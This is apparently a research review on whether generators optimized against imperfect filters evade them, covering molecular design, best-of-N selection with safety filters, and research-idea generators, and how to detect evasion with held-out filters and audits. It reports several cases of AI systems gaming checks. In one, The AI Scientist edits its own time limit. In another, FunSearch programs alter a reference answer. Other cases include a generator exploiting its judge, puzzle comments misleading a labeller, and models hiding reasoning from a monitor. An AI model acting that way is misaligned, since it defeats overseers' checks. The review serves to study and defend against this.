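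However, Langevin and colleagues had also started the generators from the held-out molecules instead of a random sample of ChEMBL, a large public database of molecules. They consider this necessary because the generators would otherwise start among molecules unlike those used to train the classifiers. But a reward for novelty could push a generator toward such molecules anyway, and the experiment doesn't show whether the classifiers would still agree on them.

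The reply weakens the case for exploitation without ruling it out, as Langevin and colleagues acknowledge. Their comparison was also lenient, because it checked average scores against a range wide enough to hold 95 percent of individual molecules' scores. An average normally varies much less than individual scores, so moderate exploitation could have gone unnoticed.

Two of the original findings still hold after the reply. On small datasets, equally accurate classifiers can give their highest scores to different molecules, so the choice of classifier affects what the generator produces. The generators also produced some molecules of little use as drugs, even in the new tasks where the control classifiers agreed with the reward. These classifiers all used the same kind of input, a list of the small fragments in each molecule, so they could easily miss the same flaws. A held-out topic filter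 would have the same weakness if it were built like the filter it checks.

### Filtering afterwards or changing the objective

Gao and Coley (2020), in *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models*, studied whether chemists could make the molecules that generators propose. They used ASKCOS, a program that works backwards from a molecule to ingredients that can be bought. They counted a molecule as synthesizable if ASKCOS found a route, so their results depend on what that program can find.

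Generators that only imitated a database produced about the same share of synthesizable molecules as the database contained. ASKCOS found synthesis routes for 68.3 percent of a sample from ChEMBL and 89.8 percent of one from MOSES, a collection that excludes molecules with structural alerts. The share was much lower for goal-directed generators given hard design goals. The table shows results for the top 100 molecules from each run.

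| Starting database and design goals | No synthesis score in the objective | With SA_Score | With SCScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL, easy goals | 60.1% | 91.0% | 77.9% |
| ChEMBL, hard goals | 30.2% | 80.2% | 55.4% |
| MOSES, easy goals | 63.5% | 92.2% | 78.8% |
| MOSES, hard goals | 32.7% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

Without a synthesis score, starting from the cleaner database raised the share of synthesizable molecules for hard goals by only 2.5 percentage points. A designer who filtered out unsynthesizable molecules afterwards would therefore have lost about two thirds of the top molecules. For several goals, few or none of the top 100 were synthesizable, particularly when the generator used a genetic algorithm.

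As an alternative, Gao and Coley multiplied the original objective by a quick estimate of how easy a molecule is to make. A molecule that scores 0.9 on the design goal but 0.3 for ease of synthesis gets a combined score of 0.27, so it ranks below one that scores 0.7 and 0.8, which gets 0.56. One estimate they tried, SA_Score, penalizes rare fragments and complex features. The other, SCScore, was trained on published reactions using the assumption that a product is more complex than its ingredients.

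Both estimates were imperfect substitutes for ASKCOS. Given a random synthesizable molecule and a random unsynthesizable one, SA_Score ranks them correctly 87 percent of the time and SCScore 61 percent. Choosing the molecule with the shorter written formula is correct 69 percent of the time. Adding SA_Score to the objective still raised the share of synthesizable molecules for hard goals from 30.2 to 80.2 percent in runs that started from ChEMBL.

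This result suggests that optimizing against an imperfect filter doesn't always teach evasion. When the generators optimized SA_Score, ASKCOS, which wasn't used in the optimization, found routes for many more of their molecules. The generators had mostly moved towards molecules that were easier to make, rather than ones that only SA_Score rated as easy. ASKCOS still found no route for about a fifth of the top molecules for hard goals, but the experiment doesn't show how many of these exploited errors in SA_Score.

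The improvement came with lower scores on the original design goal. On some tasks, the best molecule's score fell by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In some cases, however, the best synthesizable molecule scored higher than before. Gao and Coley therefore suggest that a designer who needs only a few molecules first optimize without the synthesis score and then filter the results. If the remaining molecules are worse than those the filter removed, the designer can run the optimization again with SA_Score included.

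### What a generator can exploit

A generator cannot learn to exploit a filter that is applied only after training, because the filter's results never affect the reward. *Guiding Deep Molecular Optimization with Genetic Exploration* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested a generator called GEGL with and without such a filter. In GEGL, a neural network generates molecules, a genetic algorithm recombines and mutates the best ones, and the network is trained to imitate the highest-scoring molecules from both sources. GEGL outperformed earlier methods in both tests.

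Even with this protection, ranking the molecules that pass can amplify the filter's mistakes, as with novelty scores. And if designers keep adjusting the generator until more molecules pass, their adjustments tune it to what the filter accepts.

An outside filter can also show how an objective has changed the molecules. In *FSscore*, Neeser, Correia and Schwaller (2023) first optimized a generator for docking, a computer estimate of how well a molecule fits a protein. The generator produced many greasy molecules with large systems of flat rings. They then optimized generators for ease of synthesis, using either SA_Score or their own FSscore. They trained one version of FSscore on an expert's comparisons of pairs of molecules, and the other on pairs that matched generated molecules with similar ones in Chemspace, a catalogue of compounds for sale.

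Neeser and colleagues checked the results with two common filters: structural alerts for molecules that interfere with laboratory tests, and limits on properties such as weight and solubility in fat. After optimization for docking alone, 30 percent of molecules passed. The share was 13 percent with SA_Score, 69 percent with the expert-tuned FSscore, and 73 percent with the Chemspace version.

SA_Score gave the worst result here, although it had helped a lot in Gao and Coley's experiment. The two studies measured different things, and a molecule that is easy to make can still fail the filters, for example because it is too heavy. Neeser and colleagues also looked at synthesis, and by their count only 17 percent of the molecules from the SA_Score generator were synthesizable, compared with at least 40 percent for FSscore.

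These filters weren't part of the generators' reward, so the generators weren't evading them. The pass rate fell because optimizing for one quality made others worse. The figures combine the alerts with the property limits, so it's unclear which caused most of the rejections. The results come from one protein and one type of generator. The molecules from the FSscore generator also had worse docking scores than those from the SA_Score generator.

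Guo and Schwaller (2024) argue in *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* that if designers will later judge molecules by some property, the objective should include it. When they optimized docking alone, their generator matched the best scores of methods that had used up to 40 times as many evaluations, but the molecules were heavy, greasy and unlike drugs.

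They then ran the generator with a route-finding program, AiZynthFinder, in the objective. When the objective included only docking and route finding, one version found an average of 175 molecules with good docking scores per run. AiZynthFinder found routes for 84 percent of the mutually dissimilar ones, but their average drug-likeness was only 0.36 out of 1. Adding drug-likeness and SA_Score to the objective raised that average to 0.70, and the share with routes was 91 percent, but the generator then found only about five molecules with good docking scores per run.

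The higher drug-likeness supports their argument that designers should include the properties they care about. The share of molecules with synthesis routes is weaker evidence that chemists could make them, because the same program supplied the reward and judged the result. Gao and Coley kept those two roles separate. Guo and Schwaller stress that a route from such a program doesn't guarantee the synthesis will work.

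### Two benchmarks from July 2026

Ryabchenko and colleagues set each of 22 generators to produce 1,000 molecules aimed at a protein involved in cancer, and repeated this three times. The molecules then went through a series of filters for basic properties, structural alerts, ease of synthesis, docking and three-dimensional shape. The average number left at the end ranged from 0 to 127.

The usual measures of generator quality, such as novelty and diversity, didn't reliably predict how many of a generator's molecules would survive. One generator produced about 980 different valid molecules per run, all new compared with known inhibitors of the protein, but on average fewer than one survived. Across the 14 generators in the statistical test, none of six standard measures correlated significantly with survival. However, the test could only have detected a strong correlation, because with 14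 generators a rank correlation must exceed about 0.54 to be significant, even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

The molecules that passed the filters were also about as different from known inhibitors as those that had entered them. Average similarity to the nearest known inhibitor rose only from 0.189 to 0.195. Ranking by this kind of novelty would therefore have favored neither the accepted nor the rejected molecules much on average, though this may not hold among the highest scores.

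Failing this benchmark doesn't prove that a molecule is bad. Of 126 known inhibitors, 90 passed the structural filters but only two passed the synthesis step. In a separate test of 629 known inhibitors, the route-finding program found routes for eight under the standard settings and for 230 with a much longer search. Many of the searches that still failed had reached simple ingredients that weren't in the program's catalogue. The survival counts therefore measure how well generators suit a particular set of filters.

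*MolSafeEval* (Xu, Cao et al., 2026) examined the predicted safety of molecules from 28 generators. Its system finds the known hazardous compounds most similar to each new molecule, then uses a language model to predict the new molecule's risks. Among generators that optimized a property, the one that improved it most produced relatively few molecules predicted to be non-carcinogenic, while another produced mostly such molecules but improved the property much less. However, a generator's molecules often had similar properties whether or not they were predicted to be toxic, so designers may be able to improve safety without losing much performance.

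The judge was right about 80 percent of the time across eight kinds of toxicity. If it wrongly flagged 20 percent of harmless molecules, a generator that made only harmless molecules would still appear to make 20 percent toxic ones. Xu and colleagues also warn that the judge may miss new ways a molecule can be toxic, because it relies on known examples. A generator rewarded for novelty could move towards the molecules the judge has the least information about.

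Neither benchmark tested that possibility, because neither used its filters to reward generators. The results show how often existing generators produce molecules that a separate system rejects, but not what those generators would learn from that system's decisions. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, a review from June 2026, still lists reward exploitation as a risk for generators trained by reinforcement learning.

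### How far the results apply to text

Small datasets probably cause the same problem for topic filters. A filter trained on a few dozen blocked proposals resembles the EGFR classifiers, which had only 40 active molecules split between the two halves of the data. Two filters could perform equally well on ordinary proposals and still disagree about the highest-scoring ones. Before attributing that disagreement to the generator, an operator would need to check whether the filters also disagree about unoptimized proposals.

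Gao and Coley's encouraging result applies less easily to text generators. Their generators had to change a molecule's structure to improve its SA_Score, and that change can make the molecule easier to synthesize. A text generator can lower a filter score by rewording an idea without changing the work it proposes.

Many molecule generators also write text, in a notation called SMILES that represents atoms as letters. The strings "CCO", "OCC" and "C(O)C" all describe ethanol, the alcohol in wine. Standard software can convert all three to the same canonical string, and Ryabchenko and colleagues do this to remove duplicates before filtering. If a filter checks the canonical string, writing the same molecule differently can't change the result.

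Unlike a molecule, an idea expressed in ordinary language has no canonical form. If a proposal has ten places where any of five phrases would mean the same thing, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, ways to write it. A filter that misses only one wording in 1,000 would still accept almost 10,000 versions of the same forbidden idea. A molecular filter can also misclassify a molecule, but the generator can get a different result only by proposing a different molecule.

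Small changes to a molecule also tend to have different effects from small changes to the wording of an idea. Gao and Coley note that moving a single group of atoms can mean chemists need a completely different route to make a molecule. A generator that avoids a structural alert by changing a few atoms may therefore have removed the fault, kept it or introduced a new one. But if an idea generator replaces "advertise" with "share", the toy company will still show children the same videos.

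Laboratories can settle some of these questions for molecules. Guo and Schwaller cite a project that ordered 70 computer-designed compounds, and the supplier made 58 of them. The nearest equivalent for a research proposal is to have someone work out what the project would involve in practice, which is slower than running a filter and depends on that person's judgement.

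## What has been observed in language models and AI research systems?

Experiments with language models show that ranking accepted responses by a score can raise or lower the share that break the rules, depending on the score. AI research systems have also gotten around judges and time limits. But training on safety signals has often made models less harmful, even by measures not used in training. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a research-idea generator on both novelty and a topic filter and then labels the true topics independently, so all of this evidence comes from related cases.

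### Ranking the responses that pass a safety filter

Wachi and colleagues first tested their theorems in a simulation. Of all candidates, 39 percent are permitted and pass the filter, 1 percent are forbidden and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60 percent. Contamination, the forbidden share of the candidates that pass, is therefore 2.5 percent. Permitted candidates that pass have a true quality of 0.8, and forbidden ones that pass have a true quality of 0.2. The program ranks candidates by true quality plus a random error, which has a standard deviation of 0.2 for permitted candidates and 1 for forbidden ones.

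With one candidate, 2.3 percent of the accepted picks were forbidden. With 8,192 candidates, 99.96 percent were forbidden, and the average true quality of the pick fell from 0.79 to 0.20. About 3,200 permitted candidates and 82 forbidden ones out of the 8,192 passed the filter. The best permitted score was typically about 1.5 and the best forbidden score about 2.6, because a few forbidden candidates had very large errors in their favour. When the team gave both groups the same spread of errors, the forbidden picks had disappeared by the time the number of candidates reached 32.

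The effect was much smaller with real language models. The team took 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, write 256 responses to each. They kept the responses that Llama Guard 3, a safety filter, rated at least 0.95 out of 1 for safety, and ranked them with a reward model called Beaver. They used a separate classifier from HarmBench, one of the three collections, to determine which responses were actually harmful.

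A harmful response can win either because the filter accepted no safe response to that prompt or because the harmful response outscored the best safe one. The table shows how often each happened, leaving out cases where the filter rejected everything. It also includes runs with another reward model, Skywork, and another filter, ShieldGemma. Rounding explains the small differences in the sums.

| Filter and reward model | Harmful picks, 1 response | Harmful picks, 256 responses | No safe response accepted (of 256) | Harmful response outscored safe ones (of 256) |
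|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

Drawing more responses gives the filter more chances to make a mistake, but it also makes it more likely that at least one safe response passes. With 256 responses, nearly every prompt had one. In most of the remaining harmful picks, the reward model scored a harmful response higher than every safe one.

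Beaver and Skywork were compared on the same responses, with the same filter decisions and harm labels, so the change in ranking alone reversed the trend. Beaver gave more of its very high scores to harmful responses, while Skywork gave more of them to safe ones. One possible reason is that Beaver comes from Safe RLHF, which scores helpfulness and harm with separate models, so Beaver may reward a full answer to a harmful request.

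The run with ShieldGemma is weaker evidence. Its rise of 2.7 percentage points is small next to standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, and Wachi and colleagues treat it only as a check that the pattern is similar. The split is clearer, since both harmful and safe responses passed on about 39 percent of the prompts where anything passed, and a harmful one won on 35 percent of those.

The team also tried a more cautious rule, which favours high-scoring responses but limits how far the choice can depart from a random pick from the accepted responses. In the simulation, this kept forbidden picks between 1.5 and 2.4 percent at every size. With Beaver, the rule kept the rate of harmful responses closer to the random rate than picking the top score did. But with Skywork, it chose harmful responses 8.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.8 percent for picking the top score, because the highest-scoring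 responses were safer than average.

The HarmBench classifier makes mistakes too, and some of the rise with Beaver could come from responses it mislabels as harmful. But GPT-5 mini, a separate judge that penalized both unsafe and useless responses, also rated the picks lower as the number of responses grew, while Beaver's own scores went up. The experiment ranked answers to harmful requests by a general reward. It didn't rank research ideas by novelty or train the generator.

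### Idea generators trained against a judge

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a generator of research ideas by reinforcement learning and found that it exploited its judge. The generator, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, receives a research question from a published machine-learning paper and proposes a method. A judge built from language models compares the proposal with the paper's abstract and gives a reward of 1 if the core idea matches and 0 if it doesn't. The team chose this target because language models recognize similarity more reliably than they judge novelty.

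During development, the generator earned undeserved rewards for proposals that were excessively long, for vague and generic ones, and, in the strangest cases, for ones with a placeholder where the method should have been. In those cases, the judge had been given the abstract, so it filled in the missing idea in its reasoning and then found that it matched. Vague text can therefore earn a reward either because it contains nothing a filter would flag, as with the toy company's "story layer", or because a judge supplies the missing content.

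The team responded by improving the judge. They tested each version on 177 proposals from earlier training runs, labelled by majority vote of seven experts. With the original judge, 15 percent of the rewards were undeserved. The final judge, in which two language models debate a proposal and a third decides, gave no undeserved rewards on this set. That result probably overstates the judge's accuracy, because the team tried more than 50 prompting strategies and compared changes on the same 177 proposals. The proposals also came from generators trained against earlier judges, so they couldn't include tricks that work only on the final one. If the judge rewarded 60 of the 177, for example, finding no undeserved rewards would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 5 percent.

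Salimi and colleagues report clear gains in novelty, feasibility and effectiveness when experts compared the trained generator with other systems on 30 unsolved research questions. A generator can thus exploit a judge at one stage of a project and produce better ideas after developers repair the judge.

*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) comes closer to rewarding novelty itself. It adds a reward for novelty to a reward for correct format. The system finds related papers online, measures how similar their embeddings are to the idea's, and converts the result into a novelty score from 0 to 10. An idea that scores above 5 earns the novelty reward, so a rewording that lifts an old idea from 4.9 to 5.1 earns the full novelty reward.

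Neither reward includes a topic filter. Rewards for ideas are also improving. *IdeaReward* (2026) presents a reward model for research ideas and a benchmark of 3,056 preferences, on which the model outperformed 23 alternatives. A developer could combine such a model with a topic filter, but the model's accuracy in judging ideas wouldn't show whether the filter had identified their topics.

### Research systems that got around a constraint

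Other systems have technically satisfied a constraint while defeating its purpose. *AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built or studied them. They chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection can't show how common such behaviour is.

In one account, The AI Scientist was allowed two hours to run its code. When its experiments took too long, it edited the code to extend the limit to four hours instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it added a command that relaunched its own script, which then called itself endlessly and crashed.

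The AI Scientist changed the constraint, whereas a generator that evades a topic filter changes its text and leaves the filter alone. A time limit is also exact, so anyone who reads the edited code can see that it doubled, but recognizing a disguised topic requires working out what the project would involve. The account also doesn't describe any training that rewarded longer limits. A language model may find a workaround on a single attempt while trying to finish a task, so the episode provides little evidence about what a generator would learn from training on a filter's verdicts.

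FunSearch, which evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, produced some programs that interfered with their own grading. One located the stored reference answer in the computer and altered it. This kind of exploit works only if the grader runs the generator's output as code. A topic filter only reads proposals, so the generator can evade it only when the filter misclassifies a proposal.

Selection can find a classifier's errors without any understanding of the classifier. Rainbow Teaming, a system for finding weaknesses in language models, created new prompts by varying those whose responses a classifier rated most likely to be unsafe. Its archive filled up with prompts whose responses were safe but had been misclassified as unsafe. Its developers switched to a judge that compares responses, which was harder to fool. Selecting for high ratings had favored false alarms, and selecting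 a generator for low ratings would similarly favor outputs that the classifier wrongly accepts.

ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles, shows how a judge can rely on a description of the work instead of the work itself. One language model writes each puzzle and another labels the skills it requires, so that the system can fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of skills. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the generator added comments to simple code saying that it required advanced skills. The labeller then listed those skills, so the archive seemed to fill with varied puzzles.

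Dharna and colleagues call this learned deception, but the generator may just have repeated its instructions in the comments, since the system had told it which skills to aim for. Either way, the labels were wrong, and the developers fixed this by showing the labeller only the code. The same fix would not work for proposals, because the filter receives only a description and has nothing equivalent to the code.

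The clearest case of selection producing filter evasion comes from a 2001 experiment with computer programs that copy themselves. The researchers tested every mutant in isolation and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs still became faster over time, because they had evolved to detect the test and stop copying during it, without any reasoning. However, the programs could behave differently outside the test, whereas an idea generator must get past the filter with the same text that the operator will later read.

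A novelty reward can also fail on its own, as it did for an agent playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. The agent earned rewards for screens unlike those it had already seen. It stayed in the first town, where moving water and flowers kept producing slightly different images. Similarly, a proposal can be reworded without changing the work it describes. Raising the threshold for what counted as new got the agent to explore.

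Baker and colleagues reported in March 2025 that strong pressure in training to satisfy a monitor that checks a model's reasoning for unwanted behaviour can lead the model to conceal what it is doing. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data written with repeated feedback from a safety screen could pass the screen and still make a model misaligned.

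### When training on safety signals works

Training against an imperfect judge of safety often does reduce harmful output. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier training had taught models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it. The new method judges the answer instead of the request. A reward model rates the answer's safety s and helpfulness h from 0 to 1, and the reward is

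r = h × s.

An answer can count as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it explains why it can't and offers a useful alternative.

To isolate the effect of the method, the team trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On requests that could serve good or bad purposes, the safe-completion model gave fewer unsafe answers. On clearly harmless or clearly malicious requests, the two were about equally safe overall, although the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. It was also more helpful, especially when it had to decline a malicious request.

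People who didn't know the company's policy reached similar conclusions. On 2,000 prompts related to illegal behaviour, they judged 90 percent of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent for the model trained to refuse. The share they rated as clearly unsafe fell by a third. If the new model had only learned to satisfy the policy's wording, these reviewers probably wouldn't have seen an improvement. But they had only the text to judge by, so they could have missed a harmful answer that looked harmless.

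Both models had received safety training, so the experiment compares two methods of safety training and doesn't measure its overall effect. GPT-5 showed larger gains over the older model o3, but those two models also differ in many other ways. Among the unsafe answers to prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

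Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAVeR²* that using a single safety score encourages reward hacking in models that reason before answering. They instead score models separately on assessing the request's safety, avoiding harmful content, keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning, and giving useful advice. They report better safety and fewer unnecessary refusals in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

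The AI company Anthropic had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents improved the models' scores on safety benchmarks. The best method also did well in a separate audit based on longer conversations, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. However, Anthropic notes that such audits are only proxies for real behaviour, and that it didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

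### What separates the successes from the failures?

Optimization against an imperfect judge can't be the whole explanation, since safe-completion training also optimizes against one. Most of the studies differ in so many ways that a single cause is hard to identify. The comparison of Beaver and Skywork is an exception, and it shows that the outcome depends heavily on whether the other score favours forbidden outputs.

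Whether a permitted answer can earn a good reward also seems to matter. Suppose the charity's generator is asked how to sell more cola to teenagers, and its reward is helpfulness times safety. An openly worded marketing plan might earn 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, a bare refusal 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a useful study of why teenagers choose certain drinks 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. But if the judge scores a reworded marketing plan as safe, that plan earns 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A permitted alternative such as the study therefore makes compliance easier to learn, but it doesn't remove the reward for evasion.

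Another difference is that leaving dangerous details out of a chatbot's answer makes the answer less harmful, while rewording a research proposal may leave the planned work unchanged. The success of safety training on answers is therefore only limited evidence that the same training would keep an idea generator off a forbidden topic.

Some of the contrast may also come from how researchers look for problems. Salimi and colleagues found the placeholder trick by reading what the generator wrote during training. The safety studies mostly report average ratings, and an average can improve even if a rare kind of evasion becomes more common. This happened with the filter's pass rate in the worked example of training with a divergence penalty.

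## How can one tell whether a generator has left the topic or only the filter's view?

To find out whether a generator has left a forbidden topic, someone has to judge whether the work proposed in its accepted ideas still falls under that topic. Quicker measurements can help detect possible evasion and choose which ideas to read first, but they can't replace that judgment. The filter's pass rate is the least useful of these because it rises whether the generator leaves the topic or only evades the filter.

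Suppose the charity trains its generator against the filter that accepted 815 of the first 1,000 proposals. If the generator then writes 10 forbidden proposals per 1,000 instead of 100, the filter accepts about 891. If the generator still writes 100 but the filter now misses 81 of them, it also accepts 891. The pass rate is 89 percent either way, but contamination is about 0.06 percent in the first case and 9 percent in the second. In the earlier notation,

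pass rate = pa + (1 − p)(1 − r).

Leaving the topic lowers p, the forbidden fraction, while rewording raises a, the false acceptance rate. One number can't show which of them changed.

Collecting more data from the same filter doesn't help show whether a generator has left the topic or only the filter's view. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study reinforcement learning with an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. They prove that the acceptance rate and the share of accepted answers that are wrong can rise together. They also point out that even a complete record of training, with every answer, verdict and parameter update, would look the same if the checker made no mistakes, because nothing in it depends on whether an accepted answer is correct. Any alarm based only on that record therefore goes off equally often whether or not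 some accepted answers are wrong. A person who understands the topic restriction can supply the missing information by reading the ideas.

### A second filter for measurement only

The operator trains a held-out filter on different examples and never uses it to select ideas or train the generator. At regular intervals, the operator runs the held-out filter and the training filter on the same ideas. If the generator is leaving the topic, both pass rates should rise. If it is exploiting mistakes that only the training filter makes, the rates should diverge. As with control classifiers in chemistry, the operator first needs to know how much the two filters disagree about ideas from the untrained generator.

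Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked a gap of this kind. They trained a language model to answer medical and science questions while another model, the training judge, checked each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models from different companies checked the same answers for measurement only. Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge newly counted as met and calculated the share that all three stronger models rejected.

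With GPT-4o-mini as a weak training judge, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. The problem was never visible in the weak judge's own score, which peaked at or just before the end of training. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

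One can test whether a generator has left the topic by taking the requests whose ideas the training filter used to block and now accepts, and counting how many of the new ideas a held-out filter blocks. This is more sensitive than comparing overall pass rates because it leaves out the many ideas that always passed.

A gap can exist without evasion. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a small model against deliberately flawed checkers while an exact checker scored every output. Flaws that didn't change the ranking of outputs did no harm. A held-out filter that is simply stricter than the training filter will produce a steady gap, so a growing gap is a better sign of evasion than a large one.

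The absence of a gap is even harder to interpret. If both filters miss "hydration products", both pass rates rise as the generator adopts the phrase. Even if the held-out filter catches 8 of the 81 reworded marketing plans, the gap is less than one percentage point and easy to overlook.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why adding more judges doesn't solve this. They treat each judge's score as the true quality plus an error. If an idea's true quality were one point lower and every judge's error one point higher, all the scores would be the same. The scores therefore can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the error only as much as averaging

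J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language-model judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Choosing a judge from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of judge. An operator can test a held-out filter directly by writing forbidden ideas in mild language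 and counting how many both filters miss.

### Where the filter scores pile up

The filter's scores contain more information than its verdicts. Suppose the charity's filter blocks any proposal that scores 0.5 or more. Before training, 20 of every 1,000 proposals score between 0.4 and 0.5, and 25 score between 0.5 and 0.6. After training, the counts are 90 and 5. Crowding just below the threshold suggests that the generator has changed its proposals just enough to pass. A real change of topic, such as from cola to tap water, would usually lower the score much further.

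Some permitted proposals also belong near the threshold, such as the study of teenagers who give up cola. If the generator learns to describe these more accurately, their scores can also move from just above the threshold to just below it. Crowding just below the threshold is most likely when the reward depends only on the verdict, because the generator then gains nothing by lowering the score of an idea that already passes. If the reward keeps rising as the score falls, evasive ideas may score well below the threshold instead of crowding near it.

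The most serious mistakes may not show up in a chart of filter scores. The toy company's "story layer" scored 0.11, which would place it among the harmless ideas. Confident mistakes like this also occur in practice. In tests by Wachi and colleagues, some harmful responses passed with a safety rating of at least 0.95 out of 1.

### Restating every idea in the same form

To reduce the influence of wording, the operator can have a language model rewrite each idea as three plain statements of its aim, method and expected result. The operator then filters the rewritten ideas and counts how many verdicts change. This approximates, with less effort, the same-work test, in which the operator works out what people carrying out the idea would do. For example, the toy company's study of "creativity in early learners" might become a plan to show children videos of a building set and count how many ask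 for it.

If a proposal and its plain rewrite describe the same work, the filter can't be right to accept one and reject the other. When 40 of 891 accepted proposals are rejected after rewriting, the filter has therefore made at least 40 mistakes, which can be counted without labeling any proposals. The count doesn't show which verdict was wrong in each case. Some of the 40 may be permitted studies that the filter blocks because the plain version mentions cola.

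*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) applies similar reasoning to groups of models. Contradictions that several models share give a minimum for their shared error without any labels, but errors that the models make consistently produce no contradictions. Similarly, counting changed verdicts misses a filter's error when it accepts both the mild and the plain version of a forbidden idea.

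The rewriting model may also mistakenly keep the euphemism, or invent a harmless method for an idea that doesn't have one. Mahmoud and colleagues found that in about 35 percent of the wrongly credited cases, the judge had treated something missing from the answer as present. The operator can instruct the rewriting model to write "not stated" where a detail is missing, and count those ideas separately. If their number grows during training, the generator may be learning to be vague.

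### Auditing a sample

Experts can read a random sample of accepted ideas and judge each against the restriction itself. If a fraction c of accepted ideas is forbidden, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − c)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a 95 percent upper bound on c of roughly 3/n. If experts find no violations in 300 ideas, c is therefore probably below 1 percent. Showing that c is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 ideas, or 500 hours at ten minutes each.

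These figures assume that the experts catch every violation. If they catch only 80 percent, a clean sample of 300 supports an upper limit of about 1.2 percent on the violation rate. Having two people judge the same ideas independently helps measure such errors. Afrin and Shihab show that random mistakes in a single reference can't be distinguished from an error that all the judges share, but that adding a second reference with independent mistakes makes this possible.

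The operator should read a larger share of the ideas ranked most novel, because it is most likely to use those and the ranking can concentrate the filter's mistakes among them. A random sample of 300 from 10,000 accepted ideas would include only about three of the 100 most novel.

Suppose the experts instead read 200 of the 1,000 most novel ideas and 100 of the other 9,000. They find 10 violations in the first group and 1 in the second, or rates of 5 percent and 1 percent. Simply dividing 11 by 300 gives 3.7 percent, which is too high because the sample contains so many novel ideas. Weighting each rate by the size of its group gives

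0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4%.

The 1.4 percent figure covers all accepted ideas, but the 5 percent figure is more relevant if the operator funds only ideas from the top tenth. The 1.4 percent estimate is also quite uncertain, because most of it depends on one violation among 100 ideas. The true rate in the group those ideas came from could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 5 percent.

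An audit of accepted ideas measures contamination but doesn't show how many forbidden ideas the generator writes in total. The experts also need to read a sample of blocked ideas to estimate that. The two samples give estimates of p and a. Comparing these estimates before and after training shows whether the generator has moved away from the topic, become better at passing the filter, or both.

### Tail calibration as a warning sign

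The labels from an audit can also show whether picking more novel ideas will make contamination worse. In October 2026, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proposed a test of this kind for picking the highest-scoring of N candidates. Let u be a candidate's position in the score ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at that position. The average true quality of the chosen candidate is then

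V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

As N grows, the weight N u^(N−1) shifts towards the top scores. With 64 candidates, nearly half of it falls on the top 1 percent. A fault confined to that region can therefore spoil the selection while barely affecting the score's average accuracy. Gui and colleagues prove that drawing more candidates can lower the quality of the pick only if Q falls somewhere along the ranking. Their warning sign, the tail excess, is the average true quality of the top-scoring candidates minus the average for all candidates. A negative value means the top scorers are worse on average than a random pick.

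They tested it on public data with known correct answers. The data had 32 answers to each question, from four language models. The five sets of questions covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model. The tail excess, calculated from the top four of the 32 answers, was negative in six combinations, all in programming. In one of these, accuracy was highest with 2 candidates to pick from and 5.9 percentage points lower with 32.

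The team then used half of the data to calculate the tail excess and choose a limit on N, and the other half to check whether that limit improved the results. The limit clearly helped in 9 of 130 tests. The tail excess distinguished these cases from the rest with an AUC of 0.983, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well, at 0.972. The spread of the top scores, which can be calculated without knowing which answers are right, had an AUC of only 0.355, so it could not replace the measures that use labels in this experiment.

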